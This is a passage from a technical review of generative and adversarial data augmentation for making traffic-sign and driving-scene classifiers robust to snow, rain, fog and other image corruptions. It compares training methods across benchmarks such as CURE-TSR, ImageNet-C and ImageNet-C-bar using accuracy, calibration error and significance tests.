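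As written, the formula gives both generators the same code, so they can't vary independently. For example, if the code that produces heavy snow brightens the image only slightly, the classifier may never train on heavy snow with strong glare. Two separate codes would avoid this but would make the search longer. The order of the generators also matters, because the second one alters a kind of image it wasn't trained on.

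### Reusing a generator

Since the generator doesn't depend on the classifier or its labels, engineers can reuse it on new data. Robey and colleagues give the example of a generator that learns the change from day to night on European road signs and then darkens images of American ones. They didn't test that case, but they did use a generator that had learned to darken images from the German signs to train a classifier on CURE-TSR. Accuracy on dark CURE-TSR images rose from 47.6 percent with ordinary training to 72.4 percent with MDA, 73.0 with MRT and 67.8 with MAT. This is their closest test to poor lighting, although the darkness in the test images was simulated.

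Snow did not transfer as well. A generator that learned snow from ImageNet-C raised accuracy on snowy CURE-TSR images from 52.0 percent to between 59.4 and 62.2 percent, a third to a half of the gain from a generator that learned snow from CURE-TSR itself, which reached between 72.3 and 74.5 percent. The two datasets use different snow effects, and real snow may differ from both even more.

The largest gain from reuse, 41 points, came from a generator that changed the background of handwritten digits from blue to red and did the same for Japanese characters. A background colour can change without hiding any of the character, so this result is weak evidence about fog or snow, which can hide objects.

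### How good does the generator have to be?

Robey and colleagues trained a generator to raise the contrast of house-number images and saved eight copies of it, from 10 to 4,000 training steps. They used each copy to train classifiers with MRT, repeating each run five times. Accuracy on real high-contrast images rose with the number of generator training steps. The 10-step copy produced only noise, and classifiers trained with it did about as well as those trained ordinarily. The 4,000-step copy changed the contrast of the digits while keeping them readable.

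The poor generator did not make the classifier much worse, probably because half of the loss came from clear photographs. A generator that turned a 3 into a convincing 8 could do more harm. The experiment can't separate the effects of realism and label preservation, because both improved as the generator trained.

### Searching a StyleGAN

Other researchers have searched StyleGAN, a GAN that builds an image in layers. Style inputs to the early layers control coarse features such as pose, and those to the later layers control fine ones such as colour. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, divide the inputs into a part u that determines the label and a part v that does not. Formally, they assume

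P(y | u, v) = P(y | u).

They then combine one image's u with another's v. Starting from a random v, they use gradient ascent to search for the version that is hardest for the classifier. For faces they vary only the fine styles, assuming that colours don't affect the label. This reduced the error rate of a smile detector by 21 percent.

The assumption protects the label better than a limit on pixel changes does, because it allows large changes to v while keeping u fixed. But Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely know in advance which inputs can change without affecting the label. For weather, the assumption fails when the fog is thick enough to hide the object. MUNIT's split into content and style carries the same risk.

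Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, search the coarse styles as well, along with the random noise that adds small details. For styles s, each step is

s ← s − ε · sign( gradient over s of J( f(g(s, n)), c ) ),

where g is the frozen StyleGAN, n its noise input, f the classifier and J its loss. The label c is the one the classifier considers least likely for the original image, so each step makes that wrong answer more probable. The search usually takes 2 to 10 steps and stops as soon as the classifier makes an error. The classifier then trains on equal numbers of clean and altered images.

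Gowal and colleagues leave out coarse changes because such changes might affect the label. Poursaeed and colleagues reply that coarse changes don't affect it, giving the example of a face whose pose changes but whose gender stays the same. Both can be right, because whether a change affects the label depends on the task. Poursaeed and colleagues report that changing the styles sometimes adds or removes objects. An image of a bedroom is still correctly labelled "bedroom" if its lamp disappears, but if a pedestrian disappears from a street image, the label becomes wrong for a pedestrian detector.

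For segmentation and detection, Poursaeed and colleagues use a different generator, SPADE, which draws a scene from a map that assigns a class to every pixel. The search changes the settings that control how SPADE draws each region but keeps the map fixed. The map is similar to the outlines and depth maps that Hu and colleagues use, and keeping it fixed suits driving better than a free search over styles.

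Poursaeed and colleagues report better accuracy on clean images and on images from other sources, and more resistance to recolouring and distortion. Their classification experiments use rooms, outdoor scenes, cars, cats and faces rather than weather. They also point out that adversarial training did worse than random sampling in one of Gowal and colleagues' tests, which used digits whose colours were unrelated to their values. An adversary may help more when the training data contain a misleading pattern, for example if nearly all snowy photographs show the same sign. The search could then find the combinations of sign and weather that the classifier gets wrong.

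### What freezing changes

A frozen generator doesn't change during training, so it can't learn to erase signs in response to the classifier's errors, and its snow can't gradually turn into noise. Engineers can also inspect its output before any training begins.

Freezing the generator does not prevent cycling, however. The threshold classifier in the earlier example cycled against the fog equation, which has no trainable weights. MRT and MAT reduce this risk by always including clear photographs, and MRT's random draws add variety. MDA avoids the problem because it has no adversary. Like ordinary training, it lowers an average loss over a fixed distribution of images.

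The main drawback is that a fixed generator can produce only a fixed range of conditions. If its snowy training photographs show only falling flakes, it is unlikely to produce a sign covered in wet snow, even if the classifier often gets such signs wrong. Once the classifier is accurate on images with falling flakes, further searching is of little use.

The generator's mistakes also persist throughout training. If the generator leaves the same faint texture in every snowy image, the classifier can learn to filter out that texture instead of coping with snow. The CURE-TSR gains can't come from this alone, because the test images were made with After Effects, not MUNIT.

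The generator needs examples of bad weather to learn from. These don't need labels, so they are easier to collect than ordinary training data. A car's camera could record thousands of foggy frames in one morning, and nobody would have to draw a box around each vehicle. But those frames might show only one road and one kind of fog, and the generator would then learn little else.

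## Does an adversary work better than random weather?

Searching for the hardest weather, rather than picking it at random, raised accuracy by about four percentage points in heavy rain and made no measurable difference in heavy snow. These results come from the most careful comparison so far, *From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which repeated Robey and colleagues' comparison at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and trained every classifier five times. Robey and colleagues' own scores can't answer the question because one method's accuracy differs by more than 20 points between two of their tables.

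### Traffic signs in snow and rain

They used 19,610 unaltered traffic-sign images from CURE-TSR, resized to 32 by 32 pixels. The classifier was a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. A frozen MUNIT generator made a snowy or rainy copy of each image, and the classifier trained on both. They compared Robey and colleagues' three procedures. MDA used one random code per image, MRT used ten, and MAT used ten gradient steps. The table gives accuracy on 3,334 test images at level 5, the most severe, after training on generated weather of the same level.

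| Training | Snow | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | below 70% | 57.9% |
| Random codes (MDA) | 76.1% | 59.2% |
| Hardest of ten codes (MRT) | 76.2% | 59.5% |
| Gradient search (MAT) | 75.8% | 62.8% |

In snow, the three procedures scored within half a point of each other. In rain, gradient search scored 3.6 points higher than random codes, while keeping the hardest of ten codes scored only 0.3 higher. MRT may again have been close to random augmentation, if the experiment followed the pseudocode of Robey and colleagues.

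Martínez-Martínez and colleagues also tried a hybrid that starts the gradient search from the hardest of ten random codes. It should find images at least as hard as MRT's, yet the classifier trained with it scored 60.1 percent in rain, below the one trained with plain gradient search. More searching did not produce a better classifier here, though a gap of 2.7 points could be due to chance.

The paper names gradient search the best method overall, based on a ranking across all severity levels. A method gets 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third, and its final score is the average. Level-5 gradient search had the highest score, 0.506. But winning by 0.1 points counts as much as winning by 4, so a method can have a high average even if its margins are tiny.

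### What five runs can establish

A neural network's accuracy varies with the random seed used in training, so Martínez-Martínez and colleagues used Welch's t-test, which compares two averages while accounting for the variation between runs. For each kind of weather, they compared the best random-code classifier with the best gradient-search classifier at level 5. Both snow classifiers had trained on level-5 weather, and both rain classifiers on level 2. A positive difference means random codes had the higher value.

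| Measure | Difference in points | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, accuracy | +0.3 | −1.3 to +1.9 | 0.650 |
| Snow, calibration error | +0.3 | −1.0 to +1.6 | 0.591 |
| Rain, accuracy | −4.1 | −7.2 to −1.0 | 0.016 |
| Rain, calibration error | +1.6 | −2.2 to +5.4 | 0.343 |

Only rain accuracy differed significantly, at 70.2 percent with gradient search and 66.1 percent with random codes. If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would appear in 1.6 percent of such experiments. The abstract nevertheless describes random codes as performing comparably, without a statistically significant drop, which is true only of the other three tests.

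The fourth result is not conclusive either. Running four tests makes a low p-value more likely to occur by chance, so a common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by four. Its p-value of 0.016 is slightly above the corrected threshold of 0.0125.

The other three tests don't show that the methods are equal either. A high p-value can mean that there is no difference or that the experiment was too small to detect one, and the intervals help distinguish the two. The snow interval excludes an advantage of more than about 1.3 points for gradient search, so any benefit there is small. For calibration error in rain, the interval allows an advantage of 5.4 points, which would matter in a car.

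The rain accuracy interval extends 3.1 points either side of the estimate, so an experiment of this size would usually miss a true difference of 2 points. Detecting a difference of that size 80% of the time would take nearly 20 runs per method. More runs would still measure only the variation between random seeds, not whether the result holds for a different generator or for signs on other roads.

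### Milder training for the heaviest rain

The severity of the training weather mattered more than the search. On level-5 rain, classifiers trained with random codes scored 66.1 percent after level-2 training and 59.2 percent after level-5 training. Classifiers trained with gradient search scored 70.2 and 62.8 percent. Training on milder rain therefore added about 7 points with either method, and the search added about 4 points at either severity.

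This is surprising, because a classifier usually does best on the conditions it trained on. Snow followed this pattern, with MRT and one of the hybrids doing 2 to 3 points better on level-5 snow after level-5 training. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues conclude that the best training severity depends on the weather, but they do not explain why.

One possible reason is that heavy rain hides the signs. CURE-TSR's simulated rain covers much of the scene even at level 1, so a generator that imitates level 5 may produce images with unreadable signs. The classifier would then learn little from them, or learn to guess. Level-2 rain leaves more of each sign visible and may still teach the classifier to ignore streaks. Another possibility is that the level-5 generator made poorer images. Asking people to label images from both generators could help distinguish these explanations.

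### Confidence

Calibration error measures how far a classifier's confidence departs from its accuracy. To compute it, a program sorts the test images by confidence into equal-sized groups and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. If a group's average confidence is 90 percent and its accuracy is 70 percent, the gap is 20 percentage points.

On level-5 snow, the calibration error was about 20 percent with all three generator-based procedures and 30 to 32 percent with the methods that did not use a generator. On level-5 rain, it was 20 to 22 percent with the generator and above 30 percent without it. Most of the improvement came from the generated weather, and the adversarial search added little. Training at a milder level helped slightly on mild weather. On level-2 snow, the error with gradient search was 3.6 percent after level-2 training and 4.1 percent after level-5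 training.

With level-5 training, gradient search gave an accuracy of 62.8 percent in rain and a calibration error of 20.6 percent, which is still large. If the classifier was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 83 percent, even though it misread more than a third of the signs.

### What a search costs

Random augmentation runs the generator once per training image, while MRT runs it ten times. Gradient search needs ten forward passes through the generator and the classifier, plus ten backward passes to work out how to change the code. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the hybrid needs the computation of both searches. Once trained, the classifier takes the same time to label an image whichever procedure was used.

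Gradient search had the longest measured training time, followed by MRT and then random codes. Random codes also took longer than norm-bounded adversarial training, even though that method used ten gradient steps per image. This is probably because the classifier is tiny compared with the generator, so one pass through the generator can take longer than ten steps through the classifier. With a larger classifier, the generator would account for a smaller share of the training time.

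A shorter search could reduce the computation. In Robey and colleagues' test on house numbers, gradient search did better with one step than with ten. Single-step searches are also fast when they change pixels directly. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) used them to train an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 in 1.3 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 0.8 hours for ordinary training.

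*From Snow to Rain* trains each method for the same number of epochs, though gradient search takes more computing time per epoch. An engineer could use that extra time to train on random weather for longer or to try several severities. Longer training might not help, since Robey and colleagues gained nothing from using more random codes per image. Trying several severities looks more promising, since milder rain brought a gain of 7 points.

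### AugMix as a rival

AugMix alters training images with random mixtures of simple operations, so it needs neither a generator nor examples of bad weather. The original method also includes a consistency loss, which penalises the classifier for predicting differently on a clean image and its altered versions.

In *From Snow to Rain*, AugMix did very badly. It scored about 55 percent on level-5 snow and 29.7 percent on level-5 rain, 28 points below ordinary training, with a calibration error of 54.6 percent. However, Martínez-Martínez and colleagues did not test AugMix in its original form, because they replaced its consistency loss with the ordinary loss on clean and altered images.

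The missing loss probably doesn't explain the whole failure. Kireev and colleagues also left it out, and AugMix still raised accuracy from 74.6 to 86.9 percent on CIFAR-10-C and from 47.5 to 52.3 percent on ImageNet-100-C, a 100-class version of ImageNet-C. AugMix's operations may not suit tiny traffic signs, or the code may have had a fault. Robey and colleagues' AugMix runs had also produced scores below chance on two corruptions. The 29.7 percent is therefore poor evidence that weather generators are better than AugMix.

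An earlier study from the same laboratory gave the opposite result. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and Caceres (2024), in *Towards Robustness to Natural Variations and Distribution Shift (Student Abstract)*, trained a similar small network on dark images of house numbers and tested it on bright ones. Each figure is an average over five runs, and the ± value shows the variation between runs.

| Training | Accuracy on bright images | Calibration error |
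|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.3 ± 4.3% | 47.8% |
| Random brightness changes | 77.7 ± 2.5% | 19.0% |
| AugMix | 82.6 ± 1.8% | 7.8% |
| AugMix, hardest of several versions | 82.7 ± 0.7% | 5.8% |
| Random codes (MDA) | 78.4 ± 2.1% | 7.7% |
| Hardest random codes (MRT) | 79.8 ± 0.4% | 7.0% |
| Gradient search (MAT) | 80.3 ± 0.2% | 5.5% |

AugMix had an advantage because the software function that brightened the test images also made its brightness changes during training. The generator learned brightness from photographs, so its images matched the test images less closely. But the simple random brightness changes had the same advantage as AugMix and still did slightly worse than the generator, with a much higher calibration error, so some of AugMix's success must come from the variety of its image changes.

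Searching helped little here too. Keeping the hardest of several AugMix versions added 0.1 points of accuracy. Gradient search beat random codes by 1.9 points, less than the variation between runs with random codes. On a similar task, Robey and colleagues had found gradient search 17 points worse than random codes, so even the direction of the effect varies.

Gradient search gave more consistent results, which varied by 0.2 points between runs compared with 2.1 for random codes. That difference is large even for five runs, and it matters to someone who can train only one classifier. But the hybrid searches were less consistent and less accurate than plain gradient search. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues found that no method was clearly best in further tests with changed contrast and with less training data.

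### Do small pixel attacks help?

An adversary that changes individual pixels needs no weather generator. The evidence on whether training against one improves accuracy on corrupted images looks contradictory. Rusak and colleagues found that norm-bounded adversarial training lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C by ten points. Kireev and colleagues found that it can raise accuracy if the pixel changes are kept small enough.

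On CIFAR-10-C, ordinary training gave 74.5 percent accuracy. Adversarial training with a budget of one grey level raised this to 82.7 percent, but the usual budget of eight lowered it to 73.8 percent. The smaller budget also reduced calibration error from 16.6 to 10.8 percent, but it lowered accuracy on clean images from 95.1 to 93.3 percent.

Earlier studies had tested already trained networks whose designers had chosen the budget to resist attacks and had not adjusted it for corruptions. Rusak and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified only 60.5 percent of clean images correctly, compared with 76.1 percent for the ordinary network. Much of its drop in accuracy on corrupted images may therefore come from its being a worse classifier overall, though that can't explain why it failed almost completely on fog.

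The gains were smaller on ImageNet-100, whose photographs are much larger than CIFAR-10's. The best budget there was only a twentieth of a grey level, and training with it raised accuracy on corrupted images from 47.5 to 47.7 percent but made calibration slightly worse. Limiting the total size of the change instead of each pixel's change gave 48.4 percent. Kireev and colleagues chose the budgets by their scores on the test corruptions, so even these small gains may be partly due to selection. The two studies are compatible, since small budgets help considerably on small images but hardly at all on large ones, and large budgets do harm.

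Fog is an exception even on small images. The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C for several limits on the total change to an image, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Corruption | No attack | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 types | 74.6% | 78.2% | 83.4% | 79.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 59.6% | 83.4% | 83.8% |
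| Frost | 80.6% | 84.4% | 86.9% | 79.7% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 77.5% | 61.5% |
| Low contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 63.5% | 50.5% |

Accuracy on fog and low contrast fell at every limit. Kireev and colleagues report that training with a limit of 0.1 improved every group of corruptions, but in their scores for single corruptions, the average over the weather group (snow, frost, fog and brightness) fell from 86.3 to 85.8 percent. With half that limit, it rose from 86.3 to 87.0 percent, a much smaller gain than on noise.

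A likely reason is that norm-bounded training teaches a classifier to ignore faint differences. An adversary with a budget of eight grey levels can brighten one patch by eight and darken its neighbour by eight, which cancels a difference of 16 levels, so the classifier can't rely on differences that small. In the earlier fog example, fog shrank the difference between a car and the road to 17 levels. This adversary could cancel 16 of those 17 levels, so training against it discourages the classifier from using the little evidence that fog leaves. An adversary with a budget of one level could cancel only two.

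On traffic signs, Martínez-Martínez and colleagues used a budget of eight levels and measured 54.0 percent on level-5 rain, about four points below ordinary training. Kireev's results suggest a smaller budget might have worked better.

### When is a search worth its cost?

The main argument for an adversary is that random draws can miss rare, difficult conditions. This is more likely the rarer the conditions are. Suppose the classifier fails on 1 percent of the generator's codes. Training on 19,610 images for 100 epochs involves almost two million random draws, so the classifier would see about 19,600 hard cases without any search. If only one code in a million caused a failure, random training would include about two such cases, and a gradient search could make a real difference.

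The traffic-sign generators probably resemble the first case. Robey and colleagues' codes for these images have only eight numbers, and random draws cover such a small space fairly well. The snow results fit this explanation. The rain results suggest that a search can still help, but they don't show whether it found rare conditions or just supplied heavier rain more often.

Kireev and colleagues give a second argument, about conditions between clear and severe. Random Gaussian noise on a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so its total size hardly varies, with a standard deviation of about 1 percent of the average. A classifier trained only on this noise can therefore specialise in one strength. With a noise level of 0.05, their classifier had its lowest loss near 0.05 and a higher loss on weaker noise. Adversarial training avoids this because it lowers the worst loss over all changes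 up to a size limit, including small ones.

The problem with random training has a simple remedy, however. When Kireev and colleagues left half of each batch clean and used stronger noise on the rest, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 80.5 to 85.0 percent. Norm-bounded adversarial training reached 83.4 percent, although the comparison favors training on noise because noise is also one of the test corruptions. The problem should also be milder for random weather, because the size of a code of eight numbers, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, varies by about 16 percent, and the weather procedures already train on clear images.

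An adversary also wastes fewer training images. Once a classifier assigns a probability of 0.99 to the correct label, the loss is about 0.01 and the image hardly changes the weights. The adversary searches for a replacement that changes them more. But each search takes at least ten passes through the generator, so it is worthwhile only when images are scarce or each update of the classifier takes a lot of computation. A large detector might meet the second condition, but the small network in these experiments did not.

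In rain, gradient search beat random codes at both training severities, so searching within a given range was not harmful there. The greater danger was setting the range too wide. Accuracy fell with large pixel budgets, and training on level-5 rain gave poor results. Both findings support critics' worry that worst-case training leads to unrealistic extremes.

Adversarial training can be used together with random augmentation. Kireev and colleagues developed a variant of adversarial training that uses a single gradient step to make small worst-case changes to both the pixels and the outputs of the network's inner layers. On CIFAR-10-C, it scored 84.1 percent alone, compared with 86.9 for AugMix, and the two together scored 88.5 percent. On ImageNet-100-C, adding it to AugMix raised the score from 52.3 to 54.8 percent. Adding it to Rusak and colleagues' correlated adversarial noise gave a smaller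 gain, from 57.7 to 58.3 percent.

A search should have a larger advantage over random draws as condition codes get longer, because random draws then cover a smaller share of the possibilities. But with a long code, a search may mainly find flaws peculiar to one classifier, as it did with Zhai and colleagues' adversarial rain. Correcting those flaws won't necessarily make the classifier better at reading a sign in ordinary rain.

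## Does training on one kind of weather help with another?

Training on one image corruption helps a classifier handle another mainly when the two look alike. Most of the evidence comes from noise, blur and other simple distortions, rather than from classifiers trained on snow and tested in fog. The finding still matters for weather generators, because a generator whose fog resembles a benchmark's fog can raise the benchmark score without making the classifier more robust in general.

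### Training on heavy noise

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained ResNet-50 networks to sort photographs into 16 classes, such as dog, car and chair. Each network trained on one distortion, such as blur, rotation, low contrast or noise. Each network classified pictures with its own distortion more accurately than people who saw them for a fifth of a second. The training improved accuracy on other distortions slightly in a few cases and reduced it in others.

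Most surprisingly, training on one type of noise barely helped with another. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel. The two look similar to a person, but a network trained on either one scored close to chance (6.25 percent) on the other. Training on a wider range of distortions did not solve the problem. Two more networks were each trained on every distortion except one type of noise. They did well on the distortions they had trained on but scored only 11 to 14 percent on the missing type, compared with above 70 percent for a network trained on that type.

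Hendrycks and Dietterich describe a similar failure with stability training, which teaches a network to give the same output for a noisy image as for the clean original. It did not improve accuracy on types of noise absent from training.

### Training on tuned noise

Rusak and colleagues reached a more hopeful result, which is compatible with that of Geirhos and colleagues because the two studies trained and tested their networks differently. They point out that Geirhos and colleagues used far stronger noise. They also started from a network that already recognised clean photographs and kept half of each batch clean, and got worse results when they trained from scratch. They averaged their test results over the five severity levels of ImageNet-C, while Geirhos and colleagues tested at one intermediate level, with uniform noise on grey pictures reduced to 30 percent contrast.

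The next table averages Rusak and colleagues' scores within each group of ImageNet-C corruptions. They report the score for each corruption in whole percentage points, so differences of less than half a point mean little. Speckle noise, which is stronger on brighter pixels, is not among the 15 test types. "Benchmark levels" means Gaussian noise at the same five strengths as in ImageNet-C.

| Training | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital faults |
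|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.7% | 35.3% | 46.3% | 45.5% |
| Speckle noise | 54.0% | 37.8% | 47.3% | 48.8% |
| Gaussian noise, benchmark levels | 65.3% | 38.5% | 47.3% | 49.8% |
| Gaussian noise, tuned strength | 58.0% | 42.5% | 47.8% | 51.5% |

Training on speckle noise doubled accuracy on the other types of noise, so robustness to one type of noise can carry over to others. Training on tuned Gaussian noise also raised accuracy by about 7 points on blur and 6 on digital faults, but by only 1.5 on weather, with no improvement on fog.

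Training with Gaussian noise at the benchmark's levels scored 49.2 percent overall, compared with 49.4 percent for Gaussian noise of tuned strength. But training at the benchmark's levels scored 7 points higher on noise and about 2 points lower on everything else. Overall scores can therefore be similar for a classifier that has specialised in the test noise and one that is more broadly robust.

### Measuring similarity

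Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, tested whether similarity explains which gains spread. They describe every image change t, whether it comes from training or from the benchmark, by its average effect inside a neural network:

f(t) = E over x of [ h(t(x)) − h(x) ].

Here h(x) is the list of numbers in the network's last hidden layer for image x. If two changes shift these numbers in the same way, they count as similar, even if they alter different pixels. The distance between a set of training changes A and a corruption C is

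d(A, C) = min over a ∈ A of ‖ f(a) − E over c∼C of [ f(c) ] ‖.

This "minimal sample distance" is the distance from the corruption to the closest training change, not to the average one. Suppose f has only two numbers, the corruption lies at (4, 0), and the training changes lie at (3, 0), (−5, 2) and (0, −6). The closest change is 1 unit away, but their average is 4.9 units away.

An experiment supports training on the change closest to the one the classifier will face. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise (a coloured version of salt-and-pepper noise) and motion blur. The error on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost none of it, so a few similar examples were enough.

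They then trained a network on CIFAR-10 with each of 512 combinations of nine simple operations, and used rank correlation to compare the distance with the error on each corruption. The rank correlation is 1 if combinations closer to a corruption always give lower error on it, and 0 if there is no such tendency.

| Corruption | Rank correlation between distance and error |
|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 0.90 |
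| Motion blur | 0.86 |
| Fog | 0.68 |
| Frost | 0.66 |
| Snow | 0.65 |
| Brightness | 0.27 |

The correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, but error was harder to predict for weather than for noise or motion blur. For AutoAugment, a method that automatically selects combinations of image operations, distance did not predict the error on fog at all.

The correlation could be partly due to the number of operations, because a combination with more of them is more likely to come close to any given corruption and may also be better training in general. But that doesn't explain why certain operations help with certain corruptions. Operations that move or distort the picture greatly improved accuracy on motion-blurred images, while colour changes did not. None of the nine operations is a blur, but blending shifted copies of a picture produces something like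 motion blur.

The results also suggest that one classifier can train on several kinds of weather without losing much accuracy on any of them. When Mintun and colleagues limited AugMix to a fixed list of image changes, about 1,000 random changes worked as well as an unlimited supply. Training only on the changes closest to the benchmark improved accuracy by about one point, while training only on the most distant ones lowered it by about five. Including some images similar to each condition therefore matters more than including many of them, at least for these small pictures and simple operations.

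### A benchmark of dissimilar corruptions

If similarity explains the gains on ImageNet-C, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar to test this. They wrote 30 new corruptions and selected the ten farthest from those in ImageNet-C, while keeping an ordinary network's average error about the same. They settled on the selection method before seeing results for the training methods they wanted to compare.

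The table gives the reduction in error compared with ordinary training, in percentage points. Patch Gaussian adds noise to one square of the image.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylised images | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Joint training, correlated noise | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 17.1 | 9.4 |

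Every method gained less on the new corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar than on those in ImageNet-C. Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of its advantage, while AugMix and DeepAugment, which make more varied changes, kept more than half of theirs. The new corruptions are not simply harder, since five other networks that don't rely mainly on augmentation for their robustness had error rates on them ranging from 3.4 points lower to 1.1 points higher than on ImageNet-C.

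The table includes a jointly trained classifier published by Rusak and colleagues, whose scores on single corruptions are less encouraging than its average. Its error on "blue sample noise" fell from 68.6 to 35.8 percent, but Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that this corruption resembles impulse noise and that their distance measure may not have captured the similarity. On the other nine corruptions, error fell by an average of only 0.6 points. It rose by 0.9 to 3.8 points on plasma, brown and Perlin noise. Brown and Perlin noise form broad, smooth patterns much like the benchmark's fog, which this classifier also handled slightly worse than an ordinary one. The classifier came from a single run with different training settings, so the smaller differences may not be due to the adversary.

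### How to detect a narrow gain

Suppose a generator copies the cloud patterns that ImageNet-C uses as fog, and training on its images raises fog accuracy from 46 to 76 percent. If accuracy on every other corruption stays the same, the average over the four weather types rises by 7.5 points and the average over all 15 types by 2. Both averages make the improvement look broader than it is. The classifier may not even have learned much about real fog, since the benchmark's fog doesn't thicken with distance.

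Robey and colleagues' ImageNet experiments carry this risk, because their generators learned each corruption from ImageNet-C and the test used the same corruption. Their results show that training with a generator can help a classifier handle a known effect, but they give little evidence about other kinds of weather.

Removing the test corruptions from training by name can leave similar ones in. AugMix leaves out operations that duplicate ImageNet-C corruptions, such as changes of contrast and brightness. But Rusak and colleagues note that one of the remaining operations, which reduces the number of colours, looks like JPEG compression, a test corruption.

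Testing on held-out corruption types is a stronger control if those types don't closely resemble the ones used in training. *BIRD* (2025), a study of passing robustness from one network to another, trains the first network on ImageNet-C's 15 main types and tests the second on four extra ones: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturated colour. Speckle noise resembles the three types of noise in training, and Gaussian blur resembles defocus blur. Mintun and colleagues consider these four types too similar to the main ones for such a test. By the same reasoning, if a classifier trained on haze does well in fog, that is weak evidence that training on one kind of weather helps with another.

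Dissimilarity also depends on the training method. Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024), in *Fourier-basis Functions to Bridge Augmentation Gap*, add a striped wave pattern to each colour channel, with random spacing, direction and strength. They call the images adversarial but do not search for the hardest ones. The waves raised a ResNet-50's accuracy as follows:

| Test images | Standard training | With random waves |
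|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.6% | 76.5% |
| ImageNet-C | 39.2% | 46.2% |
| ImageNet-C-bar | 39.9% | 47.6% |
| ImageNet-3DCC, corruptions based on 3D geometry | 41.2% | 46.2% |

The gain on ImageNet-C-bar is weaker evidence that robustness spread to unfamiliar corruptions than it looks, because two of the benchmark's ten corruptions are themselves wave patterns. Vaish and colleagues list both among the types that improved most clearly, and the other types on their list are all noise, not weather. The 5-point gain on ImageNet-3DCC is probably better evidence of general robustness, because its corruptions look less like the training waves.

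Scores for each corruption type can show drops that don't show up in an average. Kotyan and Vargas (2023), in *Towards Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions in Object Detectors*, trained a detector on BDD100K driving scenes with small pixel changes chosen to cause errors. An extra contrastive loss term made the network's internal representation of each altered image similar to that of the clean original. They tested the detector on all 19 corruptions (the 15 main types and the four extra ones) and measured mean average precision, which accounts for both labels and boxes.

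| Test images | Standard training | Adversarial contrastive training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 43.0% | 47.9% |
| All 19 corruptions | 31.1% | 36.7% |
| Snow | 38.1% | 28.0% |
| Fog | 33.3% | 27.2% |
| Frost | 39.0% | 46.4% |
| Spatter | 32.9% | 45.4% |
| Low or high contrast | 32.1% | 46.1% |

Performance improved on seventeen types but fell by 10 points on snow and 6 on fog. The average over the five weather types (snow, frost, fog, brightness and spatter) still rose by about 2 points, so choosing a detector by that average alone would favor the one that does worse in snow and fog.

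The score on clean images rose by 4.9 points, so most of the overall gain of 5.6 points may come from a detector that is better in general rather than more robust. Kotyan and Vargas suggest that snow and fog differ most from their pixel changes, which fits the evidence on similarity. They also suggest that snow and fog hide small objects, but the standard detector did better with the same objects hidden. They report results for only one detector and no repeated runs.

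Separate scores can also show that an average does not depend on one unusual corruption type. *STAMP* (2026), which predicts how well networks will cope with unfamiliar images, reports the rank correlation between its predictions and accuracy for each of the 15 ImageNet-C types. The correlations range from 0.756 to 0.929, so no single type produces the overall result.

### Dust and low light

According to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), data augmentation is still a dominant approach to corruption robustness, so it still matters whether training on one corruption helps with others. One search of studies from 2025 and 2026 found no table of results for models trained on each corruption in turn and tested on all the others, though it could have missed some. The search did not cover dust or low light, so transfer results for these may exist.

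The experiments above provide only indirect evidence, because neither ImageNet-C nor ImageNet-C-bar includes dust or darkness. ImageNet-C does include shot noise, which imitates the random arrival of photons. Training on speckle noise raised accuracy on shot noise from 27 to 58 percent, so noise training might help with grainy night photographs.

Airborne dust weakens contrast much as fog does, and noise training did not help with fog. Dirt on the lens is closer to spatter, which imitates drops of rain or mud. Kotyan and Vargas's detector improved by 12.5 points on spatter.

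Researchers could test this directly with the simulated weather in CURE-TSR by training a separate classifier on each of its conditions and testing it on all the others. The results would show whether one generator can prepare a classifier for several kinds of weather or whether each kind needs its own generator.

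## Do the gains hold on photographs of real bad weather?

The gains hold only partly. In the most recent studies, training on generated weather raised scores on real driving photographs by about one or two percentage points, whereas Robey and colleagues had gained 8 to 23 points in the most severe simulated weather of CURE-TSR. In the one study that compared generated weather with simple random changes to the training images, the random changes did as well in bad weather. None of these studies measured how much an adversary adds to the gains.

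### Three collections of real photographs

ACDC, on which Mahin and colleagues tested their detectors, has 4,006 labelled photographs of driving scenes: 1,000 each in fog, rain and snow, and 1,006 at night. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (*ACDC*, 2021) filmed in Switzerland for several days and kept only the stretches with intense bad weather. Annotators labelled every pixel, which took 3.3 hours per image. Each condition has 400 training images, about 100 validation images and 500 test images whose labels are secret, and the three sets come from separate places.

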